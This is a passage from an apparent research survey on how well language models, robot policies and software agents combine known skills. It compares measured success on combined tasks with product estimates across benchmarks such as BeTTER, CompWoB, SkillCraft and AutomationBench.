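The researchers tested 12 open models, including several versions of Llama and Mistral, on nine combined tasks. They varied the number of examples of each single skill and of the combination in the prompt, and shuffled their order. More examples of the combination helped, as expected, but more examples of the single skills usually made the models worse at combining them. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30.

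Given a word pair with both symbols, the models often mistakenly applied only one of the skills, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that skill. They seem to have looked for examples with similar symbols and copied the operation used there. When the researchers marked the combined examples and the questions with different symbols from those used for the single skills, adding examples of the single skills made little difference.

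This is a clear failure of independence from context. Adding correct examples lowered the chance of a correct answer to the same question, partly because the models did not recognise where each skill belonged. Performance improved when Liu, Xu and colleagues rewrote the single-skill examples as combined examples with one step marked as missing. The models were mostly small or old, and stronger ones may not need this help.

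### Learning to combine known functions

A model can also learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new or only makes it more likely to give good answers it could already produce. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two possibilities.

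The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by putting brackets around each letter or removing repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does. After that, it was given only the names, so it had to rely on what it had learned. In a second stage, some copies of the model were trained on single functions and others on pairs such as func_16(func_15(x)). The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

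The first row of the table is the product estimate, based on the 90% success rate the model reached on single functions when it practised only those. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate its own correct solutions instead of receiving rewards.

| | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Product estimate | 81% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
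| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained only on single functions performed well on each of them but could almost never apply three in a row. The product estimate was too high to be of any use for this model. Training on pairs also improved success on combinations of three, and raised success on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. The model trained on pairs still fell well short of the product estimate, and the shortfall grew with each added function.

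Yuan and colleagues let the models try each problem many times to test whether reinforcement learning had only made right answers more frequent when the original model could already find them. If a model finds the right answer once in 100 attempts, it will almost certainly find it at least once in 1,000. Training that only makes this answer more frequent therefore improves the first attempt but hardly changes the result after 1,000. The original model did catch up on problems with one or two functions, but with five functions it fell further behind the trained model, from 4 percentage points on the first attempt to about 25 after 1,024.

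A deficit after 1,024 attempts makes re-ranking a poor description of what changed, although the original model might still find the answers once in 100,000 attempts.

The errors on three-function problems also suggest this. Before practising pairs, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for instance by applying only one function, and misread the order in most of the others. Afterwards it never ignored the combination, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying single functions. Those mistakes may resemble the robots' handover failures. A function that puts brackets around every letter triples the length of the string, so the model must apply the next function to an input unlike the short strings it practised on.

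The ability to combine skills also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic skills solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After also practising pairs of string functions, it solved 35%, although it had never practised Countdown with reinforcement learning. A model that had practised string pairs but lacked the arithmetic skills solved none.

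Two other studies support this account under different conditions. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the researchers trained a network from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. After reinforcement learning, the network solved new combinations that the original network rarely solved even when given far more attempts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found the same advantage only where the model had first learned the single skills well enough. Where it had not, the model from before reinforcement learning matched the trained model within 32 attempts.

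Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) were more sceptical in *Select and Improve*. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or in either direction. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model with both methods reached at least 95% accuracy, mainly because it learned which method suits which problem. The models with one method levelled off at 50–60%, and none of them developed the other method. This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' result, because applying known functions one after another requires no new method for any single step.

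These results make it harder to forecast what a model can do. A model that fails at nearly every combination may manage many of them after a short period of further training, while its scores on single skills hardly change.

### Practising the parts or the whole

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared practice on single skills with practice on combinations more systematically. Their tasks were operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one. One copy of a model practised single operations, and another practised sequences in which each operation started from the result of the last. Both trained for the same number of steps.

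The copy that practised sequences became good at both sequences and single operations. The copy that practised single operations improved on those, but gained little on sequences of insertions and almost nothing when insertions and deletions alternated. The gap was widest in a task that required working out several intermediate results separately and then merging them. Every version of the model performed the single steps almost perfectly, but as the task got longer, the score of the version trained on single steps soon dropped to nearly zero on the whole task.

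He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the chance of failing a combined task:

P(failure) ≤ *C* × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single skills as they appear in the practice examples. *C* measures how badly those examples cover the situations that arise in the combined task. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it occurs in a correct run divided by its share of the practice examples, and *C* is the largest of these ratios.

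With perfect coverage, *C* equals the number of steps, so a 1% error rate over ten steps means at most a 10% chance of failure. But if one situation makes up only 1% of practice and occurs once in every run of the combined task, *C* is at least 100, and the bound allows failure on every run. A model reaches this limit if it always fails in that situation and nowhere else, because its error rate on single skills is then 1% but it never completes the combined task. The bad grip in the key-and-door example is a similar case.

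Merging separate results is harder still, because several steps can be ready at the same moment and practice on single skills never includes such situations. In that case, a perfect score on single skills gives no guarantee of success at combining them. He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test of calling software tools, where practice on requests that need one call did not carry over well to requests that need several.

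Pairs of skills may therefore be a better unit to practise and measure than single skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised mathematics problems joined in pairs and then attempted problems joined in threes. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model with 30 billion, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar jump in programming. Before reinforcement learning, a model solved almost no problems with certain new combinations of known features, such as a moving box with gravity. Afterwards, it wrote fully correct simulations for 60–70% of them. It still failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

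Success depends on how the steps are arranged as well as on which skills are paired. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. During training, models mastered shallow trees with evenly divided work before deep, lopsided ones. Among trees of the same depth, models remained unreliable on those that lean to the right. A symbolic model that gives each operation one success rate would predict no difference between two arrangements of the same operations.

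### Two problems in one answer

The simplest combination is two unrelated problems in one prompt. If the first answer has no bearing on the second, the product estimate ought to work well. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 250 pairs of competition-style mathematics problems and counted a run as correct only if both answers were right. The average single-run success rate was 8.2%, ranging from 2.0% for DeepSeek-R1-14B to 19.6% for GPT-OSS-120B.

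These rates equal the product of the rates on separate problems only if the model is as likely to solve each problem in the pair as it is to solve that problem alone, and success on one is unrelated to success on the other. The token limit can violate the first condition. Each run was limited to 10,240 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, and two problems in one run had to share them. DeepSeek-R1-8B used nearly 10,000 tokens on average on a single problem, so many of its joint runs probably ended before it reached the second answer.

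GPT-OSS-120B allows a fairer comparison because it used only about 2,400 tokens per problem. In a separate test, it received the second problem after finishing the first and solved it in about 62% of pairs. It did no better with eight attempts than with two, which suggests that a single attempt succeeds almost as often. If the first problems are about equally hard, the product estimate is 0.62 × 0.62, or roughly 38%. The measured rate was about half that. The comparison is rough because the single runs used different sampling settings from the other tests.

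With repeated attempts, even a model that satisfies both assumptions does worse on pairs than on separate problems. If a model solves each problem half the time, four attempts at each problem separately give it an 87.9% chance of solving both. With four attempts at the pair, it has to solve both in the same attempt, and the chance is 68.4%. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that this disadvantage holds for any such success rates and any number of attempts above one. A low joint score after many attempts is therefore not by itself evidence that a model combines skills badly.

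The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Across four DeepSeek models, success on the second problem averaged 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing about the first. It rose to 57.2% when the prompt included the first answer, and to 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. The problems were unrelated, so the first answer gave no useful information about the second. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may account for much of the change. Either way, the success rate depends on the surrounding text, so a problem has no single standalone rate to put into the product.

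Liu, Wang and colleagues also worked out when a system can safely keep an intermediate result instead of starting again. In their scheme, a program checks each result, keeps the first one that passes and retries only the current step. It gives up if *R* attempts in a row fail the check. Let ρ be an upper limit on the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α an upper limit on the chance that an accepted result is wrong. The chance of completing *N* steps with every result correct is then at least

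[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

This doesn't require the steps to be independent, although it looks like a product estimate. It does require ρ and α to hold after every possible series of correct earlier results, which is much harder to establish than a success rate in isolation. Suppose the check rejects half of all attempts, at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, and the program allows 12 attempts per step. The program will then complete 100 steps correctly more than 95% of the time. Allowing more attempts makes the program less likely to give up, but doesn't make the results it accepts more likely to be correct. A 95% guarantee over 100 steps requires that fewer than about one accepted result in 1,950 be wrong, however many attempts the program allows.

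## Robot policies asked for a new order of known steps

A robot that knows several physical steps can fail to combine them, much as Lake and Baroni's networks failed on "jump twice". *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* presents BeTTER, a simulated benchmark from April 2026 that tests for this by asking a robot to perform familiar steps in an unfamiliar order.

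The researchers fine-tuned three VLAs on demonstrations of a robot packing a fast-food order. In some demonstrations the robot packed a burger and then fries, and in others a burger and then a drink. They then asked the VLAs for fries followed by a drink. Two of the VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6, had done well on CALVIN's sequences of five tasks. The third, Being-H0.5, comes from a team that shares members with the benchmark's team.

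| VLA | Burger, fries (trained) | Burger, drink (trained) | Fries, drink (new) | Lowest product estimate for the new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% | 27% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% | 26% |

The last column follows from the two trained rates. Write *b*, *f* and *d* for the chances of packing the burger, the fries and the drink, and suppose that each stays the same wherever the item comes in the order. The trained orders measure *b* × *f* and *b* × *d*, so

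*f* × *d* = (*b* × *f*) × (*b* × *d*) / *b*².

Since *b* is at most 1, the estimate for the new order is at least the product of the two trained rates. All three VLAs fell below that minimum. The researchers don't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 trials per order. In that case, a policy with a true rate of 30% would do as badly as GR00T-N1.6 about one time in ten. The other two results would be much less likely to occur by chance.

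### The wrong first step

BeTTER uses objects and positions from the training data, so that the robot has already learned the movements it needs. The researchers call this *kinematic isolation*. If the robot fails, it probably chose the wrong step rather than being unable to carry out the right one.

When the researchers asked for fries and a drink, the policies tended to reach for the burger. Every training episode had begun with the burger, so a network could imitate them all by grasping the burger whenever it saw a full tray and using the instruction only to choose the second item. The researchers call this *behavioural inertia*. The mistake comes at the first step, before any earlier skill has moved anything, so it can't be a handover failure like those of the household robot.

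The movements were not entirely familiar, though, because in training the arm reached for the fries only after putting down a burger, while in the test it started from its resting position. That difference could explain a clumsy attempt at the fries, but not why a robot would pick up the burger instead.

Another BeTTER task, about making coffee, shows a similar shortcut with words. GR00T-N1.6 had to pick one of two objects. It chose correctly every time when told to take the top or the bottom one. When it was told to take the red or the blue one, in a layout where the colours had swapped places since training, it chose correctly in only 5% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was responding to the colour words. It seems to have learned "red" as a command to move down, because the red object had been the lower one in training.

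### A burger that nobody packed

In a companion test, the researchers kept the same instruction but changed the scene. Every training episode for the fast-food order began with two burgers on the table, and the robot packed one of them first. When the test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and moved on to the fries. The researchers report no success rate for this test.

In a STRIPS model, packing a burger adds the fact packed(burger), and the robot should move on to the fries only when that fact holds. The policies appear to have relied on a different fact, that one burger was left on the table.

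| Moment | packed(burger) | One burger on the table | Correct next item | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training episode | false | false | burger | burger |
| After the first step in training | true | true | fries | fries |
| Start of the test | false | true | burger | fries |

The two facts agree at both moments in training when the robot had to choose an item, so the demonstrations didn't show the network which one to use. In the test they no longer agree, and the policy treats a visual cue as the effect of a step that never happened. A single crude rule would produce both failures with the fast-food order: if there are two burgers on the table, pack one, and if there is only one, pack the other item.

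The researchers found related errors on a physical robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations, some of which showed the arm putting a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket. If the lemon was already in the basket at the start, the arm often froze instead of fetching the mangosteen. If the lemon was missing from the scene, the arm packed the mangosteen. A STRIPS planner would give the same plan in both cases, since only the mangosteen is left to pack. The researchers attribute the freezing to conflicting cues, since the lemon in the basket indicated a half-finished task while the arm's position indicated the start of one. When the mangosteen was missing instead, the arm packed the lemon and then closed its gripper on empty air where the mangosteen used to be.

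### Why a score of 97% can hide the problem

On LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for robot arms, the same three VLAs score 96.9% (π0.5), 97.0% (GR00T-N1.6) and 98.9% (Being-H0.5). The researchers fine-tuned them on demonstrations from all four LIBERO task groups and tested them on tasks from the same groups, using a fixed camera. If BeTTER tested policies this way, it would include only "burger, then fries" and "burger, then drink", and a policy that always starts with the burger would lose no points for doing so.

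A network without pre-training on robot data scored 97.4% on LIBERO, slightly more than π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6. A LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence of what a policy learned before fine-tuning. The same network fell clearly behind on CALVIN, where the test environment is new. Researchers have to change LIBERO before they can use it to measure recombination. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), for example, adapted the LIBERO environment to test new combinations.

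Recombination does not, however, explain the whole difference between 97% and 5%. π0.5 completed only 60% and 45% of the orders it had trained on, so BeTTER's packing task is harder even without a new order. The researchers also fine-tuned for half as many steps as on LIBERO. The fairer comparison is within BeTTER, where π0.5 drops from an average of 52.5% on trained orders to 5% on the new one.

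### Two training orders out of six

The policies trained on only two of the six ordered ways to pack two of three items, and the burger came first in both. One can object that nobody could learn from these demonstrations that the items can be packed in either order, because they fit "start with the item named first" and "start with the burger" equally well. Redhardt and colleagues found that networks generalise badly when the training combinations leave this kind of gap.

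*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) divides the loss on new instructions into three parts. Single elements of the instruction may be more or less common than in training, familiar elements may appear in new combinations, and the scene and the required movements may change along with the instruction. "Fries, then drink" involves all three, because fries had never come first. A cleaner test would add "fries, then burger" and "drink, then burger" to the training data. Every item would then have come first at least once, so a failure on "fries, then drink" would be harder to blame on an item never having come first.

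The objection is a good defence of the networks, but not of the symbolic model. Someone who had watched the robot pack all three items would naturally write three operators, which together allow all six orders. To predict the failures, the model would need to include which item the training episodes began with, a fact about the robot's past that doesn't appear in any camera image. One could instead treat "burger, then fries" and "burger, then drink" as two indivisible skills, which would be accurate but would predict nothing beyond the two orders already tested.

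The VLAs had also been trained on many other instructions before BeTTER, which might have taught them to begin with whatever comes first in the request. Fine-tuning can erase the effects of such earlier training. When the researchers fine-tuned all of GR00T-N1.6 on the small BeTTER dataset, it lost much of its earlier knowledge, so they froze the parts that process images and language and trained only the rest. The model still succeeded at the new order only 15% of the time.

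### Robots that go against their training data

Evidence that robots can recombine skills appeared in the same month. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a newer VLA from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5. Its training data come from many kinds of robot, videos of people and failed attempts. Each demonstration comes with extra information, such as a description of the current step, a rating of how well the robot performed, and sometimes a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The researchers tested π0.7 without fine-tuning it for individual tasks.

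Two of the tests, like BeTTER's, reverse what the training data show. In the data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, and gave one point for each of 12 objects. They also asked the robot to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had collected data only for moving food from the fridge to the microwave. A STRIPS model with operators for opening, closing, taking out and putting in would cover both directions.

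π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and its successor π0.6 on both tasks, which the older models found difficult. Ai and colleagues show the scores only in a graph, and the scores include partial progress. In the fridge task, opening and closing both doors earns four of the six points even if the plate never moves. The robot also needed help with this task from a separate image-generating network, which drew a new picture of the desired scene at each step, or after four seconds if the step was still going on. Without the pictures, π0.7 did poorly. Part of the recombination therefore took place in the image network, which had learned from large amounts of material from the web.

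For longer new tasks, a person at first had to choose the steps. Ai and colleagues say that just asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, because the task has several stages and can take five minutes. The robot could do it when someone coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second network to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with this network as with a human coach. The system had learned a new order of steps from language alone, without new demonstrations of the movements.

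Overall, Ai and colleagues say that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. In one new pairing, it folded a T-shirt with a large industrial robot, although all the folding data came from other robots. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding a shirt with this robot for the first time.

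The researchers also tested whether variety in the training data matters. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short new tasks, the first version did much worse, although both had the same amount of data. This supports the objection that BeTTER's policies had too few orders to learn from. It also means that π0.7's results don't show that it would pass BeTTER, since it might well pick up the same habit if it were fine-tuned on two orders that both start with a burger.

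It is hard to tell how new the new tasks are. The company's own robot data contained no episodes of the air-fryer or bagel tasks, but similar appliances appeared in the videos of people and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks are truly unseen in such a large collection, and argue that recombination amounts to remixing known behaviours anyway. That answer is fair for a user who wants a task done, but it is less helpful for forecasting, because the 60–80% success rate was measured on combinations that may closely resemble ones in the data and could be too high for combinations that don't.

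Another company, Generalist, has shown its GEN-1.5 model using familiar movements with unfamiliar tools. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with that instead. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. The demonstrations came without success rates, so they don't show how often a new combination works.

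### Choosing a step and carrying it out

A robot that is given the right step at the right time can still fail to carry it out. *World Action Planner* (2026) reports on five tasks that required new combinations of skills, with 50 trials per task. When a vision-language model chose the steps and the robot executed them directly, the robot succeeded in 42% of trials. A second version also used a network that predicts the results of movements, and searched for movements that would bring the robot into a state from which it could complete the next step. Success rose to 72%. Many of the original failures therefore occurred because the robot began a step from a state in which it could not complete it, and better choices of step alone would not have prevented them.

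Some newer tests deliberately don't require the robot to choose the order of steps. *Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a two-armed robot has learned to pick up bowls with its left arm first and must now start with its right arm or use both at once. Each arm receives an instruction for every phase, so the robot only has to execute the new order. A policy could do well on this test and still get the order wrong when it has to work it out from a single request.

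Engineers can also keep the order out of the robot's movement network. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026), a language model interprets the task once and breaks it into steps, which separate skills carry out with ordinary motion planning and feedback control. For a new task, the engineers rearrange the existing skills and add only the missing ones. This reuse cut setup time by 40–80%. Such a program starts the fries skill when the plan calls for fries, whatever came first in earlier tasks. The symbolic model then fits better because engineers built the system with separate skills, as they did for the robot arm in the SkillWrapper experiments.

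## Web and software agents on combined tasks

Software agents avoid most of the physical problems that robots face. A button on a web page responds the same way to every click, and a tester can read the exact contents of a database before and after each step. Web and office tasks therefore put a neural network in a world close to the one a symbolic model assumes. Actions in these tasks still have consequences that text puzzles lack. For example, an agent that submits an order form twice has placed two orders.

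### Two web tasks on one page

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, an early test of this kind. It combines tasks from MiniWoB, an older collection of about a hundred small web tasks such as ticking boxes, entering a password or closing a dialog window. Each of CompWoB's 50 tasks puts two to eight of these on one page or a short series of pages and joins their instructions with "and then". The agent succeeds only if it completes every part.

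The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Prompted agents are general language models that receive written guidance and a few worked examples. Fine-tuned agents are smaller models trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations of the single tasks. In the main experiment, neither kind saw a demonstration of a combined task.

| Agents | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Combined, first step named last |
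|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, GPT-3.5 (average of three) | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Prompted, GPT-4 (best) | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned (average of three) | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned, HTML-T5++ (best) | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

If an agent completes each part 94% of the time, the product estimate is 88% for two parts and 61% for eight. The GPT-3.5 agents' success rate of 24.9% is far below even 61%, although 30 of the 50 tasks have only two parts.

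The comparison is rough. The 94% averages over easy and hard single tasks, while the combined tasks mostly use easy ones, so the estimate should be higher. Two other differences would lower it. Each agent's prompt for a single task contained examples of exactly that task, whereas on a combined task one of the three agents received examples of only one part. The combined tasks also had longer pages and instructions.

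HTML-T5++ allows a cleaner comparison because Furuta and colleagues list its success rate on each individual task. CompWoB has 20 pairs in which both tasks are easy, and the model completed each of these tasks about 100% of the time when given it alone. The product estimate for the pairs is therefore also about 100%, but the measured success rate was only 73.9%. For another ten pairs, which combine an easy task with a somewhat harder one, the estimate is at least 94% and the measured rate was 51.1%.

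The prompted agents often left out a step or used the wrong operation for one. One was told to select an option labelled "yE" and then enter "Juan" into a text field, but it typed both into the text field. In the pairs that share a page, the agent fails because another task is nearby, which violates independence from context. Both parts are there from the start, so this differs from the bad grip, where the first step spoils the conditions for the second.

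On the 20 easy pairs, the GPT-4 agent succeeded 71.5% of the time when its prompt contained examples of the two parts, and 82.9% of the time when it contained two examples of the pair itself. So about two thirds of the gap between 71.5% and the estimate of 88% came from not having seen the combination.

The product estimate was much too high but useful for ranking the tasks. Across CompWoB, the product of the single-task success rates correlated at 0.69 with the average success of five agents, so it accounts for about half of the variation between tasks. Success tended to be lower on tasks with longer instructions or more deeply nested pages. These factors are hard to separate because a task with more parts has both a lower product and a longer instruction.

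### The same steps in a different sentence

The last column of the table comes from a version of CompWoB in which the first step appears last in the instruction, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". The page and the correct order of steps are unchanged, so a planner would produce the same plan. The GPT-3.5 agents lost another 6.9 percentage points, and the fine-tuned models lost another 23.8.

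The fine-tuned models may have started with whatever the instruction named first, and the results for different kinds of task support this. When both parts were on the same page, the new wording cut HTML-T5++'s success on easy pairs from 74% to 36%. On five tasks that move from one page to another, such as from a login form to an inbox, success fell only from 70% to 65%. An agent that sees only a login form can't begin with the inbox, so the page sets the order even when the model fails to get it from the instruction. The difference between the two drops is large, although there were only five multi-page tasks.

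For a symbolic model, this is a problem with the request rather than the skills. An engineer could avoid much of it by having a separate program order the steps, as in some robot systems.

### More parts on the page

The models tested in CompWoB are long out of date. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) describes an extension, CompWoB+, with 100 tasks for each number of parts from three to eight. The two models in the table below are newer than those in CompWoB, though small by current standards. The forecast for eight-part tasks is the three-part success rate raised to the power 8/3, which assumes that each part succeeds equally often however many parts a task has. The last column gives the results with TTED, a method the paper proposes for improving web agents at test time.

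| Model | Three parts | Eight parts | Forecast for eight | Eight parts with TTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 92% | 88% |

Both models did much worse than forecast, so each part became harder as the researchers added others to the page. By contrast, in CALVIN, where a robot receives one instruction at a time, π0.5 stayed close to the same kind of forecast for five tasks.

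TTED brought both models to within four points of the forecast without changing the tasks. This suggests that the models could carry out the parts and that much of the loss came from how they handled the combination. However, TTED may also improve success on three parts, which would raise the forecast.

### Saved skills that call one another

An agent can also combine skills by writing programs. In *SkillCraft*, a March 2026 benchmark by Chen, Gai and colleagues, an agent that has found a useful series of tool calls can save it as a small program, called a skill, and run it again on other inputs. These skills have parameters in place of particular names, so each one is lifted by design.

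The benchmark's 126 tasks repeat similar work for several items, for example fetching and analysing the records of five software projects. A saved program can call only the basic tools in the flat version, but in the nested version it can also call other saved programs, up to ten levels deep. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average number of tokens used, in millions.

| Model | No saved programs | Flat | Nested |
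|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% (1.23) | 90% (0.26) | 79% (0.60) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% (1.36) | 96% (0.40) | 96% (0.63) |

All three columns use the same tasks, so the table compares ways of organising the work rather than single tasks with combined ones. Saving programs made both models much cheaper to run and slightly more successful. Nesting the programs lowered GPT-5.2's success rate by eleven percentage points but left Claude Sonnet 4.5's unchanged. In the nested version, often 95–99% of the calls to saved programs ran successfully.

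Chen and colleagues trace one failure through three levels. The task was to write encyclopedia entries for several dog breeds.

1. The lowest program, get_breed_profile, fetches a breed's record. For some rare breeds, the record has no entry for temperament, so the program returns a null value, which marks missing data.
2. The middle program, analyze_breed_complete, calls the first one and tries to split the temperament into separate words at the commas. It can't split a null value, so it stops with an error.
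3. The top program, compile_breed_encyclopedia, runs the middle one for each breed. The error stops it too, and the whole compilation fails because of one missing entry.

In a simple symbolic model of these programs, get_breed_profile would add the fact have-profile(breed), which would be the only precondition of analyze_breed_complete. This model would predict success for every breed. To predict the failure, it needs another predicate, has-temperament(breed), which plays the same role as good-grip in the example with the key. The missing predicate is much easier to find here than it would be for a neural policy, because anyone can read the line of code that splits the text.

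The lowest program did nothing that would count as an error, but like the household robot that stopped once the can was in view, it finished without leaving in place what the next step needed. This kind of problem does not show up in the success rate for calls until a later call fails.

Even with a 97% success rate per call, failures add up over a task that needs several calls. If a task depended on eight such calls, the product estimate would be 78%, close to GPT-5.2's score. Eight is only an illustrative number, but the example shows that the drop to 79% could happen without any unusual interference between programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score shows that a model can avoid the loss, perhaps by testing its programs better or recovering when one fails.

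Flat programs probably hold up better because the language model receives the result of each call before it makes the next. If the temperament is missing, the model can write the entry without it. In a nested program, the null value passes straight to code not written to handle it. Chen and colleagues add that finding the cause of a nested failure often takes more effort than redoing the work with flat calls.

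Flat programs also carried over well to new tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 16 of the 21 hardest tasks without saved programs and 19 when it could use programs it had saved on easier tasks of the same kinds. In a smaller test, four models each completed all eight hard tasks with programs that Claude had written. These results are good evidence that well-tested code combines much as an action model assumes, although tasks of the same kind closely resemble one another.

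The amount of work a saved skill covers also affects task success. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) had 11 models save either one skill per task or one per subtask, as written notes or as code. Whole-task skills lowered average success by 1.2 percentage points as notes and 4.1 as code, while subtask skills raised it by 1.9 and 0.5 points, respectively.

The effect was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro on AppWorld, a set of tasks across nine simulated apps. Code for whole tasks cut its success rate from 68.1% to 52.3%, while code for subtasks raised it from 68.3% to 77.5%. A record of a whole task contains details that don't apply to the next task and can mislead the model. GPT-OSS-120B was an exception and did slightly worse on AppWorld with subtask skills as well.

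Feng and colleagues also looked for a way to tell in advance which skills would help. They measured how closely a skill matches real tasks and how evenly its relevance is spread across them. Neither measure alone predicted success, but their product did. Because computing the product requires only the text of the skills and the task descriptions, it can help in choosing between sets of saved skills. However, it gives no preconditions or effects from which to predict the outcome of a particular sequence.

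### Work that spans several applications

Office work often requires an agent to carry information from one application to another. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests this with tasks based on workflows from the automation company Zapier. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to find the right functions itself, follow written business rules and ignore misleading records. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places. In April 2026, when the test was introduced, the best models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks.

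Scores have since risen. Yang, Xu and colleagues (*CompoWorld*, 2026) compared models on AutomationBench in September 2026, and the best, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 38.5% of the tasks. They used version 1.0.6 of the benchmark, so part of the rise may come from changes to the test. The public set has 600 tasks, 100 in each of six areas of business (*AssetForge*, 2026). The table gives full completions and average scores with partial credit for some of the models.

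| Model | Partial credit | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.2% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.2% | 36.3% |

A model's partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks it completes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a slightly lower partial score than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its completion rate was eight percentage points higher. This can happen because a model that fails badly on some tasks but meets every requirement on others completes more tasks than one that misses a single requirement on almost every task, even if both meet the same share of requirements overall.

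The choice of score therefore matters when comparing published results. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes an independent run on 657 private tasks. Its headline score is the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a rule, which can't be compared with the share of whole tasks completed.

Few of the failures come from running out of steps. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives agents up to 50 steps per task, and they rarely use them all. The number of applications does not fully explain the failures either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 28% of AutomationBench's tasks but 68% of AppWorld's without any saved skills. AppWorld documents its functions, whereas agents in AutomationBench have to discover the ones they need.

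Some requirements also matter more than others. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave agents browser tasks that end in a finished product for someone to use. The agents earned moderate partial scores, but the best one fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks. Mistakes in visual steps made the product unusable even when the agent had completed more than half of the other steps.

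*OS-Omni*, from November 2026, contains 300 tasks on desktop, mobile and web systems. All three frontier models tested outperformed people on Linux, but the best results were 33.5 percentage points below human performance on iOS and 25.6 points below on macOS. An operator for "save the file" might therefore need a separate success rate for each operating system, much as "open the door" did for different doors.

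*OS-Omni* (2026) also gives two examples of agents that navigated an interface but got the result wrong. One submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five confirmed travel bookings, the number requested, but duplicated one and omitted another.

The transfer shows how a symbolic model can omit a costly side effect. If its operator adds the fact transferred(rent), applying it twice produces the same set of facts as applying it once, but the bank moves the money twice. To represent the difference, the model needs a predicate or a number for the account balance. The agent has a related problem, since it has to keep track of which steps it has completed.

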